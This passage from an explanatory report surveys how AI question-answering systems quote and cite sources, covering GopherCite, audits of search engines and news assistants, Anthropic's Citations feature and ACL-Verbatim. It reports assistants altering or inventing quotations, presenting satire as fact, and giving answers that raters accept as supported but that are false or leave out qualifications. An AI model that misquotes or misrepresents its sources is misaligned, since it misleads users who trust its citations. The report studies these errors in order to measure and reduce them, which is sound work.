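On Natural Questions, the threshold removed 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. Declining 30 questions at random would have removed only about six bad answers and 24 good ones, so the reward model helped identify bad answers. On ELI5, where more of the answers were bad, the threshold removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

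### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Gopher without search or quotations scored 21.2% on the second measure, so the added training and quoting made almost no difference to that score.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, and raters accepted them as support for the answers.

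Requiring a quotation encourages this kind of error. Few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something can find little to support the true answer. Other negative claims have the same problem. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which no short quotation could establish.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

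In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 annotators check four commercial products that answered questions with citations. Each product received 1,450 questions. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5. The last column shows how closely sentences matched the wording of their sources, from 0 to 100.

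| Product | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96, so the products with the most accurate citations seemed the least helpful. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because copied text almost always matches its source but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were precise but its answer was of little use.

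The explanation is reasonable, but four products are too few to establish it. The usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points, and the link between copying and precision (a correlation of 0.80) depends entirely on Bing Chat. Among the other three, Perplexity copied the least and had the highest precision. Pham and colleagues' later training experiments are better evidence that a model can improve its support score by copying while its answers get worse.

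### Quotations in news answers

In February 2025, the BBC published an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave the assistants access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, they found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

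The 13% includes both small changes of wording and outright inventions, which can differ greatly in how much they mislead. A string match against the cited article should catch nearly all of both, but it would not catch most of the other errors. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* describes an answer from Gemini containing the false claim that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit.

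The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC then ran a larger audit with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four assistants gave in May and June 2025. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. The accuracy figure includes factual errors as well as misquotations, so it isn't a misquotation rate. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

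When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment but changed the tense of the quotation and added the words "non, non" at the end. Restoring the original wording would not have fixed the answer's two other errors. Gemini presented the segment, which was satire, as fact, and the link beside the quotation led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

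In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. In October 2025, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test of newer models, in which six chatbots answered 2,100 factual questions based on that day's BBC reporting. The best systems answered more than 90% correctly when they could choose from a list of options, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answer. The test measured whether chatbots get the facts right, not whether they quote accurately, so it can't update the 13% figure.

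None of these audits can show whether training a model to quote reduces fabrication. A product combines a model with a search engine, hidden instructions and other software, and an auditor can't change one part while holding the others fixed. The fall from 51% to 37% could come from a better model, better search or both. The auditors also had no version of the same product that answered without quotations. The reviewers worked for the organizations whose reporting the products used, and those organizations want more control over how AI companies use their work, so some of the reviewers' judgments may be strict. Checking whether a quotation matches an article leaves much less room for opinion than deciding whether an answer gives enough context.

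### Inserting stored text

A developer can prevent misquotation by not letting the model write the quoted words. In January 2025, Anthropic released a feature that works this way. Software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing the pattern earlier, under the name Deterministic Quoting, though building it took complicated code.

Anthropic's *Citations* explains that software first divides each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer and indicates, in an internal format, which sentences support each claim. Finally, software replaces these indications with the stored text and its location. In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The software copies the first 20 characters of the document and attaches them to the model's claim that the grass is green.

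In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic promised that citations would always contain valid pointers to the documents, though a valid pointer only means that the text exists at that location, not that it supports the claim. The company also reported that, in its own tests, the citations feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotations. Claims may also appear without a citation. Anthropic warns users who extract data from documents that the feature doesn't guarantee a citation for each field, and that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or none.

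The feature makes an answer easier to check, but the model writes only a pointer to the evidence instead of quoting it as a rationale. The evidence therefore never appears in the model's output, where it might guide the answer.

The guarantee also applies to the stored text, which may differ from the original document. Anthropic's software extracts a PDF's text before dividing it, and it can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. A developer can also supply a title and background notes that the model reads but can't cite, so a claim based on them would have no citation.

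### Returning only extracted text

A stricter design removes the model's own sentences from the reply. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about more than 100,000 papers on language technology by returning only passages from them. The paper calls this approach hallucination-free, which is accurate in the sense that every word of a reply is quoted.

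A search component finds the passages, and a small model with 150 million parameters labels each token in them as evidence or not. It was trained on about 21,000 examples labeled by a much larger Qwen model. The researchers tested it on 20 queries with five passages each, in which they marked the relevant text by hand.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's trained model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
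| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

Precision here is the share of returned words that the researchers had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the model returned. F1 combines the two. About a third of the words the best system returned were therefore unmarked, and it missed more than half of the marked ones. Its main advantage was that it often returned nothing for irrelevant passages. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, 53 of which had no relevant text, while the Mistral model did so for 35.

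These percentages are rough, since the test has only 100 passages. Recski and colleagues also found it hard to decide what counts as relevant, and they couldn't properly measure how often annotators agreed.

### Errors that exact wording leaves

One query in the ACL-Verbatim test was about the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. The search found a passage with many statistics about a hate speech dataset but nothing about downsampling. Several models returned text from it anyway, including tables of dataset sizes. A reader could easily mistake one of those genuine numbers for the answer.

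Sometimes the search doesn't retrieve the right passage, and extraction can't fix that, however accurately it copies. The researchers generated another query from a 1991 paper that gives three conditions for treating two sequences as equivalent, but the search returned five passages from four other papers.

When asked whether microwaves destroy nutrients, GopherCite answered "No" and added that microwaving might help food retain nutrients. Its quotation limits the second claim to "some cases". GopherCite left out that limit, but raters still accepted its answer as supported.

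That reader could at least find the limit in the quotation. If the qualification is in the next sentence of the source, a short quotation leaves it out. GopherCite's reward model would miss it too because, like the raters, it is given only the quotation. Anthropic's feature quotes whole sentences, so it keeps any condition within the quoted sentence. ACL-Verbatim selects individual tokens, so it could cut a sentence just before "unless".

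When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave "Saturday 17th March, 1977". It quoted the right verse word for word, but the verse contains no date. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

The designs differ in which of these errors they allow.

| Design | Misquotation | Wrong passage | Missing qualification | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
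| Model writes the quotation freely (Pleias-RAG) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Software restricts the model to exact text (GopherCite) | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Software inserts stored sentences (Anthropic) | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| System returns only extracts (ACL-Verbatim) | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Left to the reader |

A system that returns only extracts can't state a false conclusion because it doesn't state conclusions at all. For the Mother Love Bone question, it could return the sentence about Andrew Wood's death and the one that names Wood as the singer of the other band. The reader would still have to connect them, and would have no warning if the search had found only one.
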